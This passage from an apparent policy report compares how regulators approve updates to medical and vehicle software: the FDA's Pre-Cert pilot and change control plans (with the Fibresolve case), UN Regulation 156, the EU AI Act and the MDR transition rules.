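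The appraisals also suggested a way to detect cosmetic compliance. Appraisers learned more from indicators that showed a process working over time than from written procedures alone. The least mature companies could show that they followed their documented processes. More mature companies could show that they monitored safety indicators, and the most mature could name occasions when they had improved a process or a device because of an indicator. A firm would find it hard to invent such an occasion, because an appraiser can ask to see the release that changed and talk to the engineers who changed it.

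The FDA found that appraisals would not be enough to replace device-specific clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The statement about moderate-risk devices leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some of them. Lenz read it more strongly, as a sign that Class II devices still need premarket review. On either reading, the finding removed much of what Level 2 had offered.

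This limit probably applies to other methods besides the FDA's. A company can test every release of a heartbeat app carefully and still have built it on a medical idea that doesn't work. A regulator can learn from the company's process whether the app does what the engineers intended, but needs clinical evidence to know whether that helps patients. An appraisal is therefore probably more useful for later updates than for a first release, because by the time of an update somebody has already examined the medical idea.

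The FDA concluded that it could not practically run the programme under existing law. It wanted legislation to add a new route alongside the old ones, but did not say which powers it needed. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's digital health centre, said the change "may not require much", according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022). Thompson thought the FDA could already do a lot by approving a protocol for a product's future changes, the idea behind the change plan (PCCP).

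### The question the pilot did not ask

The pilot did not measure whether certification made companies invest more in safety, and it could hardly have done so. The FDA did not plan to certify any company during the 2019 tests, and every product went through ordinary review, so the time saved, S in the small model of a firm's choice, was zero. Participants may have invested in the hope of a later advantage, but the tests compared two kinds of review, not the behaviour of companies with and without a certificate.

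According to O'Leary, companies that had invested in continuous integration and deployment, meaning automated systems that combine, test and release new code, coped better with changes and fixed problems faster. This fits the idea that the same safety infrastructure can make a company both quicker and safer. But these companies had built their systems before any certificate existed, presumably for commercial reasons, so their example cannot show that a certificate would persuade others to do the same. Outsiders also cannot check how strong the connection was, because the FDA reported only general observations and kept participants' commercial information confidential.

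### A certified update process for vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone further than the FDA. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, requires manufacturers to obtain a certificate for their software update process. It builds on type approval, which is how Europe and many other places usually approve vehicles. An authority tests a representative vehicle, then permits the manufacturer to sell others of the same design.

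A manufacturer whose vehicles can receive updates must now show the authority its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates. It cannot get a new vehicle type approved without a certificate for this system. In the EU, the requirement began in July 2022 for new types whose makers update approved characteristics after registration, and it extended to new types generally in July 2024. Later dates apply to vehicles of existing types, the last of them in July 2029, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by VCA, the British approval authority.

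To qualify, a manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, find the vehicles an update is meant for and confirm that it suits their hardware. It must also be able to identify which other systems the update might affect and protect the update from tampering. VCA assesses these abilities by auditing the management system and interviewing the people involved, an approach it calls very different from that of conventional vehicle rules. The authority must then test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe, which makes cosmetic compliance harder. For example, if the documents describe how a vehicle recovers from an interrupted update, an inspector can interrupt an update to check that the vehicle recovers that way.

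The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the manufacturer at any time and withdraw the certificate. The Dutch authority continuously verifies compliance using information from the manufacturer, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

#### The version identifier

An authority also needs to know which software is running in a vehicle that left the factory years ago. The regulation uses the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) for this, where "X" stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the system. Regulation 79 covers steering, so in the example from UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156*, an identifier for steering software would start with "RX79" and continue with the manufacturer's own number.

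The manufacturer must keep a register of all the software behind each identifier, including checksums, which are short codes that show whether anyone has altered a file. An inspector can plug a reader into the vehicle's diagnostic port, read the identifier and look it up in the register. The manufacturer has to change the identifier only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, but the register must include smaller changes too. The manufacturer may instead keep the identifiers off the vehicle and declare the software versions to the authority.

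#### Updates that still need approval

A manufacturer with a certificate must still assess whether each update affects a system that the authority has approved, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. A new layout for the music player would normally raise none of these problems, so the manufacturer could document the update and send it out. If an update makes the steering assistance turn the wheel more sharply, the old test results might no longer cover the vehicle. The manufacturer would then have to go back to the authority, which could accept the change under the existing approval or require another test.

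The manufacturer therefore makes the initial decision, as a device maker does under the FDA's rules for software changes, but the vehicle authority examines the procedure for making that decision before the first update goes out. This is a modest form of process approval because it covers only changes that do not affect the approved characteristics. The more dangerous changes go back for review.

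The regulation sets extra conditions for wireless updates. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the update, the driver must be able to learn what it will change, and the manufacturer must prevent driving during installation if that would be unsafe. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This last requirement covers only installation problems, so it does not oblige the manufacturer to be able to reverse an update that installs correctly but makes the brakes respond late.

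### Problems in the first years

Most of the UN documents from 2025 and 2026 indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, concern legal and administrative problems with the regulation. They contain little about failures on the road, but they show where a certified process fits badly with an older system of product approval.

In March 2026, Germany reported a case in which an authority in one country had certified a manufacturer's management system and an authority in another had approved the vehicle. This made the vehicle harder to assess and the rules harder to enforce. Germany proposed that the same authority should do both. The United Kingdom objected that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. The UK suggested that authorities exchange information instead.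 By May, the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal on the requirements for approval authorities.

Older cars caused another problem, because type approval traditionally ends when production ends, but owners may need updates for many years afterwards. A proposal of May 2026 would amend thirteen UN regulations so that a manufacturer can extend an approval to update cars already on the road, even after it has stopped making them. It would also allow separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. Until governments settle such points, a manufacturer with a fix for an old car may be unsure how to get it approved.

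The penalty for losing a certificate is also limited. Existing vehicle approvals remain valid when the certificate expires, so a manufacturer can keep selling the types it already makes. It can't get new types approved, which matters a lot to a company about to launch a model but little to one that isn't. The regulation's clause refers to expiry but not withdrawal, and in May 2026 a UN working group was still reviewing proposals on the continued validity of approvals.

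#### Finding out whether it made cars safer

The regulation does not make this easy to measure. A manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval and whether the update passed its tests. These records describe the update before release and need not include how many vehicles later malfunctioned or how long the manufacturer took to correct the fault.

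Counting the recalls that manufacturers resolve by wireless update would fill only part of the gap. Such a recall means a fault got past the manufacturer's tests, but also that the manufacturer could fix it without bringing cars into a workshop. A rise in these recalls could therefore reflect worse software or quicker repair. An evaluator would need to know how dangerous each fault was, how long it had existed and what share of the affected vehicles installed the fix.

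A better option would be to use the EU's staggered dates to compare software faults in vehicle types approved shortly before July 2024 with faults in types approved shortly after. The difference would probably understate the effect, because a manufacturer that builds an update system for its new models is likely to use it for older ones too. Companies that finish vehicles in several stages, such as makers of specialised trucks, might be a cleaner comparison group because some of their deadlines come later. However, their vehicles differ from ordinary cars.

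### Choices for the designer

The two schemes differ in almost every choice that the designer of a certification regime has to make.

| Choice | FDA precertification plan | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that volunteer | Manufacturers that want approval for vehicles with updatable software |
| What a certificate brings | No review for some products and lighter review for others | The right to seek approval for new vehicle types |
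| Who appraises | The FDA during the tests, perhaps accredited third parties later | A national authority or a technical service it designates |
| How often | After events such as a merger or repeated safety problems | At least every three years, with checks at any time |
| What the firm reports | Indicators that it largely chooses itself, perhaps quarterly | Records of each update, available to the authority |

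The UN scheme can raise the minimum standard, but it gives manufacturers no reason to exceed it, because they all need the same certificate and careful ones gain no advantage over those that barely pass. The FDA's plan offered firms a real benefit for qualifying, so its appraisal had to be much better at excluding firms that write the documents but don't follow them.

#### Which indicators

A firm that chooses its own indicators will tend to choose flattering ones. The FDA wanted to accommodate different kinds of company, but one of its examples illustrates this risk. An imaginary company measured how well it learned from real-world data by how quickly it brought changes to market and by the ratio of positive to negative reactions to new features. These headline indicators rewarded speed and popularity, although the company also considered critical defects and complaints when it analysed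 its progress.

Even standard indicators are easy to distort. One formula in the FDA's final report divides the number of critical defects by the number of all reported defects. A company with 10 critical defects among 100 scores 10%. If its engineers log another 100 trivial defects, its score improves to 5%, although patients are no safer. Another formula measures the share of repaired defects that engineers did not have to reopen. If they repair 50 and reopen 10, the company scores 80%, but it can score 100% by recording each returning fault as a new one. A company that never rolls back an update also gets a perfect score for downtime during rollbacks.

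A regulator can make it harder for firms to distort their indicators by asking for the raw event logs as well as the finished percentages. The FDA found that companies could usually extract the indicators from logs they already kept, so the extra cost should be modest. With the logs, an appraiser can recalculate the scores using the same formula for every firm and check whether a "new" defect resembles an old one. Pairing indicators that are hard to distort at the same time also helps. For example, a company that hides defects to lower its defect count will have trouble explaining a rise in complaints about the same product.

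The best evidence is probably a demonstration in which an appraiser chooses an old release at random and asks the company to restore it on a test system that afternoon. How easily the company does this will show whether it has rehearsed the procedure or only written it down.

#### Who appraises, and what counts as the firm

Government appraisers have less reason than private ones to please the company, but there may be too few of them. The FDA planned to eventually accredit private appraisers and monitor the quality of their work. Vehicle authorities already designate outside technical services, and aviation authorities go further and delegate some certification work to aircraft makers' own staff.

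Whoever appraises firms, a firm should not be able to choose the most lenient appraiser. Germany's proposal would require a manufacturer to get its certificate and its vehicle approval from the same authority, but the manufacturer could still choose a lenient authority for both. Authorities could discourage this by publishing how many firms each of them fails and by sometimes repeating each other's audits.

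The FDA would have let each company choose which business unit to put forward for certification, because practices vary within a large organisation. A company could therefore have sought certification for its best team and later moved products or staff into that unit. Indicator reports would have covered only that unit, so they would not have revealed problems elsewhere in the company. A safer rule would require the unit to include everyone who writes, tests or releases code for the products that will use the fast route, and would require a new appraisal if those people change.

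#### How often

A fixed date gives a company time to prepare, and a software company can change a lot in the three years between appraisals. The people who impressed the appraisers may have left by the second year. Appraising firms after every serious event, as the FDA planned, directs attention to those with known problems, but it also gives firms a reason to hide problems and misses those that have avoided such events only by luck.

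It may be better to schedule checks by number of releases than by date. Over three years, a company that updates monthly ships 36 versions and one that updates weekly ships about 156, which gives the second over four times as many chances to cause harm between appraisals. A regulator could require a short check after every 20 releases, in which it picks a few of those releases at random and asks to see the tests that engineers ran on each. The firms that release most often under this route would then face the most frequent checks.

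## Approving a plan of future changes

While the FDA was testing whether it could certify whole companies, it also developed a narrower idea, the change plan (PCCP), which it proposed for AI devices in an April 2019 discussion paper. With a change plan, the agency would only have to judge a list of changes to one product, which is much easier than judging a company.

Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, giving the change plan the clear legal basis that Pre-Cert never had. A company with an approved plan needs no new submission for changes consistent with that plan. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that the section covers every type of medical device, including those without software.

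Detailed advice for makers of AI devices took longer. The FDA issued a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 with a new legal source for its definition of AI, because the president had revoked the executive order behind the old one. The structure of a plan stayed the same. Plans are optional, so a company can still submit each significant change for review.

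### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change and the performance the changed device should reach. If the maker of the brain monitor wants to retrain the algorithm behind one of its measures, "improve the algorithm" would be too vague, but "retrain it on recordings from more patients, with the same inputs and outputs" might be specific enough. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) says the company should also explain whether updates will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. Security patches and other changes that never needed review don't belong in the plan.

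The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new recordings will come from, who will label them and how the company will keep test recordings apart from those used for training.
- Retraining practices specify which parts of the algorithm may change.
- Performance evaluation sets out the tests and the pass marks.
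- Update procedures cover how the company will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards.

A company without labelled test recordings or version tracking would struggle to write a convincing protocol and struggle more to follow it. The protocol therefore relies on some of the safety infrastructure that a careful firm already has.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, because two changes that are harmless separately may interact. If the monitor's maker retrains the algorithm and also adds support for a new sensor, the retrained algorithm may receive signals unlike those it was trained on. The company has to explain how the tests in its protocol would catch this problem.

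### Changes outside the plan

An approved plan does not allow a device to learn without limits, acquire a new intended use or replace its model freely, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. For example, the monitor's maker could not use a plan to start marketing its product as a test for epilepsy. The FDA has not published a complete list of acceptable changes. The team reviewing each device decides which changes to accept, so a company cannot be sure in advance how much its plan may cover.

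When a new version is ready, the company checks whether the plan lists the change, and whether it made the change by the approved methods and met the approved performance requirements. If so, it documents the change and releases the version. Otherwise it follows the ordinary rules for software changes, which usually require a new submission, because a plan contains only changes significant enough to need one.

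Suppose the protocol requires the monitor's readings to agree with the correct ones in 95% of stored recordings, and the retrained version manages 94%. The company can't lower the pass mark on its own, because changes to an approved plan generally require review too. It can keep working on the algorithm or submit the retrained version to the FDA. If it releases a version without a required submission, the device is adulterated and misbranded under the law, as the agency warns in its clearance letters (FDA, 2025).

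A rival seeking 510(k) clearance can compare its product with a device that has a plan, but only as that device was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, changes that the FDA never reviewed individually could gradually become the standard for other companies' products.

### One update from start to finish

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, is one of the few devices with detailed documentation of an update made under a plan. It analyses chest CT scans to help physicians recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases. Its output is either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive".

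The FDA first authorised the device in 2024. The company had tested it on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The device flagged 41% of the patients with IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 87% of the others (its specificity). In the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reviewers objected that the company had chosen a different comparison for each measure, and that both choices favoured the device. They also worried that the scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment. They found a "small probable benefit" and required a study of the device's performance after release.

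Imvaria's paper on the update, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), describes the change plan as part of the original authorisation, but FDA records show that the company added it later. The FDA received the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the CT scan.

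For version 2, the engineers kept the original model and added a vision transformer, a type of model that relates every part of an image to every other part. They also added the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath) as inputs. The system combines the two models' results, or uses only the original model if the extra information is missing.

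The engineers trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1 and tested it on the 300 patients from the original study. No patient was in both groups. A model can partly memorise the patients it was trained on, so testing it on them would overstate how well it works on new patients.

| Measure, all 300 patients | Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
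| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Change in sensitivity | Less than 10 points worse | – | +3.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | Less than 10 points worse | – | +1.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met all four requirements, but the improvement was small. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. Ten disagreements are too few to rule out luck, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the gains as modest and not statistically significant. Both versions flagged only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lungs still worked well, so the update did not improve detection of the cases that are hardest to spot.

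The device is meant for thin-slice scans, which 137 of the patients had. Among them, version 2 found one more of the 40 IPF patients and correctly ruled out IPF in two more of the other 97. Its specificity was 84.5%, with a 95% interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true figure for these scans could be below 80%.

#### How strict the tests were

A ten-point margin seems large for a device that finds fewer than half of the patients with IPF. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, performance could fall a few points with every update and end up far below the original. The fixed minimums prevent this, and they were stricter than they look because there were so few patients. To show that sensitivity is above 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a version has to find about 33 of the 83 IPF patients. Version 1 found 34, so an update could have missed only one more.

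Reusing the same 300 patients is a more serious weakness. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that this is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, and it allows an exact comparison of the two versions. But a test set becomes less reliable each time a company uses it. Suppose engineers try ten inadequate versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure would be lower because similar models tend to fail on the same patients. Imvaria also reported testing only one modification, but the problem will grow if the company uses these patients for later versions.

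Good results on the old scans, which date from 2005 to 2018, also do little to resolve the FDA's doubts about modern equipment. Carvalho and colleagues describe a better arrangement, in which the company builds each new test set from both old and new data.

The plan probably saved little time on this first update. Imvaria waited 130 days for approval of the plan, while the median 510(k) review of an AI device in 2024 took 151 days (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). The company could develop version 2 during the wait, but most of the benefit will come with version 3 and later.

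### How many devices have plans

Few companies have followed Imvaria's example. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4%) had plans. Almarie and colleagues found a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

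Part of this gap arises because Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases, whereas Almarie and colleagues read the agency's summary of each device. The databases don't reliably record whether a device has a plan. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint using data up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans, and for nine of them the database and the summary disagreed. If Dabek and colleagues missed plans at that rate, the true number would be about 58, or 7% of their devices. They date the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, but in February of that year the FDA created a class of imaging software defined partly by having such a plan, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*.

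Dabek and colleagues also counted more devices per year. Their 794 devices average about 265 a year, while Almarie and colleagues found 168 for 2024, perhaps because the FDA's list was still incomplete when Almarie and colleagues consulted it in May 2025. If the 2024 total were 265, the 28 plans they found would be about 11% of that total.

The rest of the gap is unexplained. The preprint found only 12 radiology plans from all the years before 2025, while Almarie and colleagues counted 15 in 2024 alone, though both counts came from reading the summaries. Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans across all specialties by the end of 2024. Almarie and colleagues may have included summaries that mention a plan the FDA had not authorised, but their description of the method doesn't make clear whether they did.

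Uptake is at least growing. Of the 34 radiology devices in the preprint, 22 received clearance in 2025. Carvalho and colleagues counted 53 plans for devices of all kinds by the end of 2024, most of them for devices without AI. By April 2026, the count in the preprint was 170.

#### What the public can learn from a plan

Dabek and colleagues also checked whether public documents described four elements of each plan: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of plans. The list of changes was public for 90%, but the impact assessment for only 72%. Companies that described how they would notify users usually relied on revised labels or instructions, which a busy physician can easily miss. Only 30% of these companies promised to contact users directly.

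More importantly, the preprint found that public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring of performance, or how far performance would have to drift before a company retrained its model. The full plans may contain this information, but hospitals can't see it, so it doesn't help a careful company win customers. Pre-Cert's private indicator reports would have had the same problem.

### Why so few companies use them

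Few companies have used this route, even though it removes months of review. This suggests that shipping sooner is not their main aim, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Timing accounts for some of it. The FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 162 days for AI devices, so a typical device authorised before mid-May 2025 would have entered review before the guidance was final. About 28 of the 36 months that Dabek and colleagues studied fall before that date.

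Plans may also offer companies too little benefit. A plan covers a few changes to one product, and many software updates never needed review. A company that expects one major change in five years has little reason to write a plan, especially if the plan doesn't let it release its first update any sooner. It might be able to use a Special 510(k) instead, which is a shorter review for some changes to a company's own device. Plans could be more useful for Class III devices, whose makers must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Carvalho and colleagues counted 53,315 supplements for 1,678 such devices, or about 32 each. But every AI device in Almarie and colleagues' 2024 sample was in Class II.

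Or the barriers may be too high. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that companies may wait to see whether plans deliver the promised savings. On a forum for quality managers, an anonymous practitioner answering a question from Quinn complained that the FDA had narrowed colleagues' plans so much that the colleagues gave up. The practitioner suspected that the FDA would struggle to accept a new model that solves nine test problems instead of eight but fails one that the old model got right. This is one person's account, and Fibresolve is a counterexample, since its version 2 made two new mistakes and still met the requirements of its plan.

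These explanations call for different responses. If plans cover too few changes to be worth the effort, a regulator could let them cover more. If the application takes too much work, the regulator could simplify it. But if companies are giving up because they cannot specify a credible test, relaxing that requirement would admit the firms that the route should exclude. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart from the number of authorised plans. It could learn more by publishing how many plans companies propose, how many they withdraw and which changes reviewers strike out.

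### Who holds plans, and whether their devices are safer

Dabek and colleagues found that the process was generally accessible to manufacturers with differing levels of experience. That is mildly encouraging, because much of the cost of safety infrastructure is fixed, which could let large firms dominate. But experience with the FDA is not the same as size, and neither shows how carefully a firm tests its products. In Almarie and colleagues' sample, 17 of 71 American devices (24%) had plans, compared with 11 of 97 foreign ones (11%), perhaps because American firms are more familiar with the agency.

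None of these studies compares recalls of devices with and without plans, and the numbers are still too small for a useful comparison. About 6% of AI devices in one study were recalled, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, so we would expect recalls of only about three of Dabek and colleagues' 43 devices. Even if plans halved the risk, the difference would be one or two devices.

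Researchers also can't easily tell which updates companies have made under their plans. Companies record these updates in their own quality systems and file nothing new with the FDA, so the public databases contain the plans but not the versions released under them. A recall of a device with a plan might concern its original version. To compare failures per update, an evaluator would need each version's release date and the number of devices running it. The FDA could require companies to publish this information as a condition of having a plan.

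#### Why a past clearance is not enough

In April 2026 the FDA had to choose between approving plans for future changes and granting a broader exemption to experienced firms. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, wanted the agency to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. To qualify, a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier clearance for a related device and a robust plan for monitoring its products after release, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

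The agency refused, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It argued that a past clearance does not prove that a manufacturer is good at developing such devices, or that it would use the same methods for the next one. Its evidence was that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar authorised device.

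Reviewers may have issued a hold only because they needed better evidence, so a hold doesn't mean that a device was dangerous. It still suggests that experience is a poor substitute for examining the test itself. The FDA recommended change plans to achieve some of the petition's aims. Under a plan, reviewers can reject an inadequate test before the company relies on it, whereas the petition gave them no way to evaluate each company's monitoring arrangements.

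### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU included a similar idea in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that many AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act because a notified body must assess them before sale. The company must repeat the Act's assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) also states that changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the company determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

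Fibresolve shows that Articles 3(23) and 43(4) fit together somewhat awkwardly. Engineers retrain the system and release a new version; it does not learn by itself, so the explicit exemption in Article 43(4) might not cover it. The company could still argue that a planned update falls outside the definition in Article 3(23).

The Act is much less specific than the FDA about what a company has to write. It requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. It does not require a separate protocol with pass marks for each change, or specify what happens if a new version fails to meet them. Carvalho and colleagues criticise the lack of objective criteria for deciding which changes need a new assessment. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Khan and Saeed noted in September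 2026 that supporting guidance and standards were still evolving.

This vagueness could weaken the incentive to invest in safety. If a notified body accepts "retraining to improve accuracy" as a planned change, a firm without a proper test set can qualify as easily as a firm that has built one. In the small model of a firm's choice, this raises q, the chance that a firm passes on paperwork alone.

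There is still time to be more precise, because the definition in Article 3(23), although it has applied since February 2025, has little practical effect on medical devices until the duties for high-risk systems begin. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, moved that date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even then, a manufacturer with an exemption under the AI Act will still have to follow the EU's separate rules on changes to medical devices, for which the Commission has proposed its own version of the change plan.

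## Changing the rules without freezing updates: EU medical devices

Those separate rules are in the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which replaced two older directives on 26 May 2021. Thousands of existing devices needed new permissions, and the EU had to avoid leaving hospitals short of equipment during the change. It therefore let companies keep selling their old devices for a few more years, provided they did not change them significantly. A hip implant can easily stay the same for that long, but a software company has to change its product to improve it.

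### Why the EU replaced its directives

The reform followed scandals over breast implants and hip replacements, according to *Medical devices would face stricter EU regulation under EP vote*, a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. The breast implant scandal was a case of cosmetic compliance. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected the company regularly but announced its visits, and employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old directive did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

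The MDR requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers and more thorough assessments from notified bodies, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit them unannounced at least once every five years.

The MDR also moved much medical software into higher risk classes, which run from Class I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Under the directives, most software sold separately from a machine was in Class I, so its maker could declare that it met the rules without involving a notified body. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is now at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.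 A small company with a diagnostic app therefore had to find a notified body, often for the first time.

Legislators soon saw that such companies would not be ready. Brennan (2019) reported in *European Parliament Committee Signs Off on Second Round of MDR, IVDR Corrigenda* that some Class I devices in this position, including some software, would have until May 2024. Legislators made the change through a corrigendum, a procedure normally reserved for technical corrections.

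### The shortage of notified bodies

The notified bodies also needed new designations, because their designations under the directives did not carry over. Very few had a new one when the MDR took effect, which created a bottleneck, according to the European Commission. There are now 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR.

According to the Commission's January 2023 figures on the backlog, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. More than 21,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire from January 2023 through May 2024. At the existing pace, the Commission expected notified bodies to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by the end of that period. Old and new certificates don't match one to one, but the shortfall was clearly large. In a 2022 survey by the industry association MedTech Europe, companies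 said certification took 13 to 18 months on average.

Complaints have continued even though there are now more notified bodies. In August 2026 TMF (2026), a German platform for medical research, still described certification as lengthy and unpredictable, and said that authorities and notified bodies interpreted the rules differently. It considered better rules for digital devices especially urgent.

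Unpredictable waits also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. If the wait depends mainly on how busy a company's notified body is, a company with excellent tests waits about as long as one with mediocre tests. Better tests may mean fewer questions once the review begins, but the company cannot count on reaching the market sooner.

### What an old device may change

Suppose the maker of the brain monitor has a European certificate from before May 2021. It can release a new version under that certificate only if it meets several conditions in Article 120 of the MDR. The device must still comply with the old directive and must not present an unacceptable risk. The company must also follow the MDR's newer rules on post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and it must not have significantly changed the device's design or intended purpose.

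The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities meet under the Commission's chairmanship, explained the last condition in guidance known as MDCG 2020-3, which it revised in 2023. We can apply it to four of the monitor's possible updates:

- **A security patch.** This is not a significant change, so the company can release it.
- **A fix for a bug that poses no safety risk.** This is not significant either.
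- **A new measure that helps physicians diagnose seizures.** A new diagnostic feature is significant. The company cannot sell this version until the monitor has a certificate under the MDR.
- **A retrained algorithm for an existing measure.** A changed algorithm generally counts as significant, so this version would probably have to wait too, even if its readings were more accurate.

A bug that does endanger patients is harder to classify. The group does not treat a design change as significant if it is part of a corrective action that a national authority has assessed and accepted. The company can therefore fix the bug, but it has to involve the authority. There is no similar exemption for an update that only makes the device work better.

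The FDA would also let the company ship the patch, and would review the new measure only against the version it had already cleared. In Europe, the notified body would have to assess the whole monitor, including the unchanged parts, against stricter rules. Fibresolve's second version, with its new model and extra inputs, would almost certainly have been a significant change under this guidance.

### Reasons to leave a product alone

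A company can keep selling an old device without a new certificate until the transition ends, but it needs the certificate before making even one significant improvement. A company that intends to stay in the market must eventually pay for certification anyway, so the improvement only brings the cost forward. For a company that plans to retire its product when the transition ends, certification is an extra cost that few improvements would justify. The rule therefore discourages improvement most for the oldest products, which may need it most.

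Waiting for a notified body has the same effect on companies that have already applied. If the retrained algorithm would prevent one wrong diagnosis a month and certification takes 18 months, 18 more wrong diagnoses occur during the wait. Some caution is reasonable, since nobody outside the company has checked that the new algorithm is better. But the company may keep selling the old algorithm, which nobody has assessed under the stricter rules either.

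The rule does give software companies one good reason to get certified early. Once the monitor has its new certificate, its maker can improve the device under the MDR's ordinary procedures, while a rival with an old certificate cannot. This matters a lot to a company that updates its product monthly, but hardly at all to a maker of hip implants.

It is unclear how many updates companies have withheld, because they don't have to report improvements they decide not to make. The evidence that they withdraw products is somewhat better. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported that recertification costs and bureaucracy have driven some products from the market, above all highly specialised devices that no other company can replace. The European Commission says only that onerous requirements "may prompt" companies to discontinue devices or delay their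 launch. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients, so later evaluations should have better data.

Some companies have also turned to the US. In MedTech Europe's 2022 survey, about half of respondents said they were giving, or would give, the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices. These were stated intentions, collected by an association that wanted easier rules, so they probably overstate the change.

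An evaluator could measure the freeze more directly by using the version histories that app stores publish to compare updates in the US and Europe, since many medical apps are sold in both. If an app with an old European certificate received new features in the US but only bug fixes in Europe, and European users received those features soon after the app obtained its MDR certificate, the transition rule would be the most likely cause of the delay.

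### More time for products already on sale

The transition was originally due to end in May 2024. In early 2023 the European Parliament approved an extension after pressure from the device industry and EU member states, according to Cooley's *The European Parliament votes in favor of amending the transitional provisions* (2023). The extension kept the safety requirements the same but gave manufacturers and notified bodies more time to meet them. The new deadline is 31 December 2027 for Class III devices and most Class IIb implants, and 31 December 2028 for most other devices, including software that moved up from Class I.

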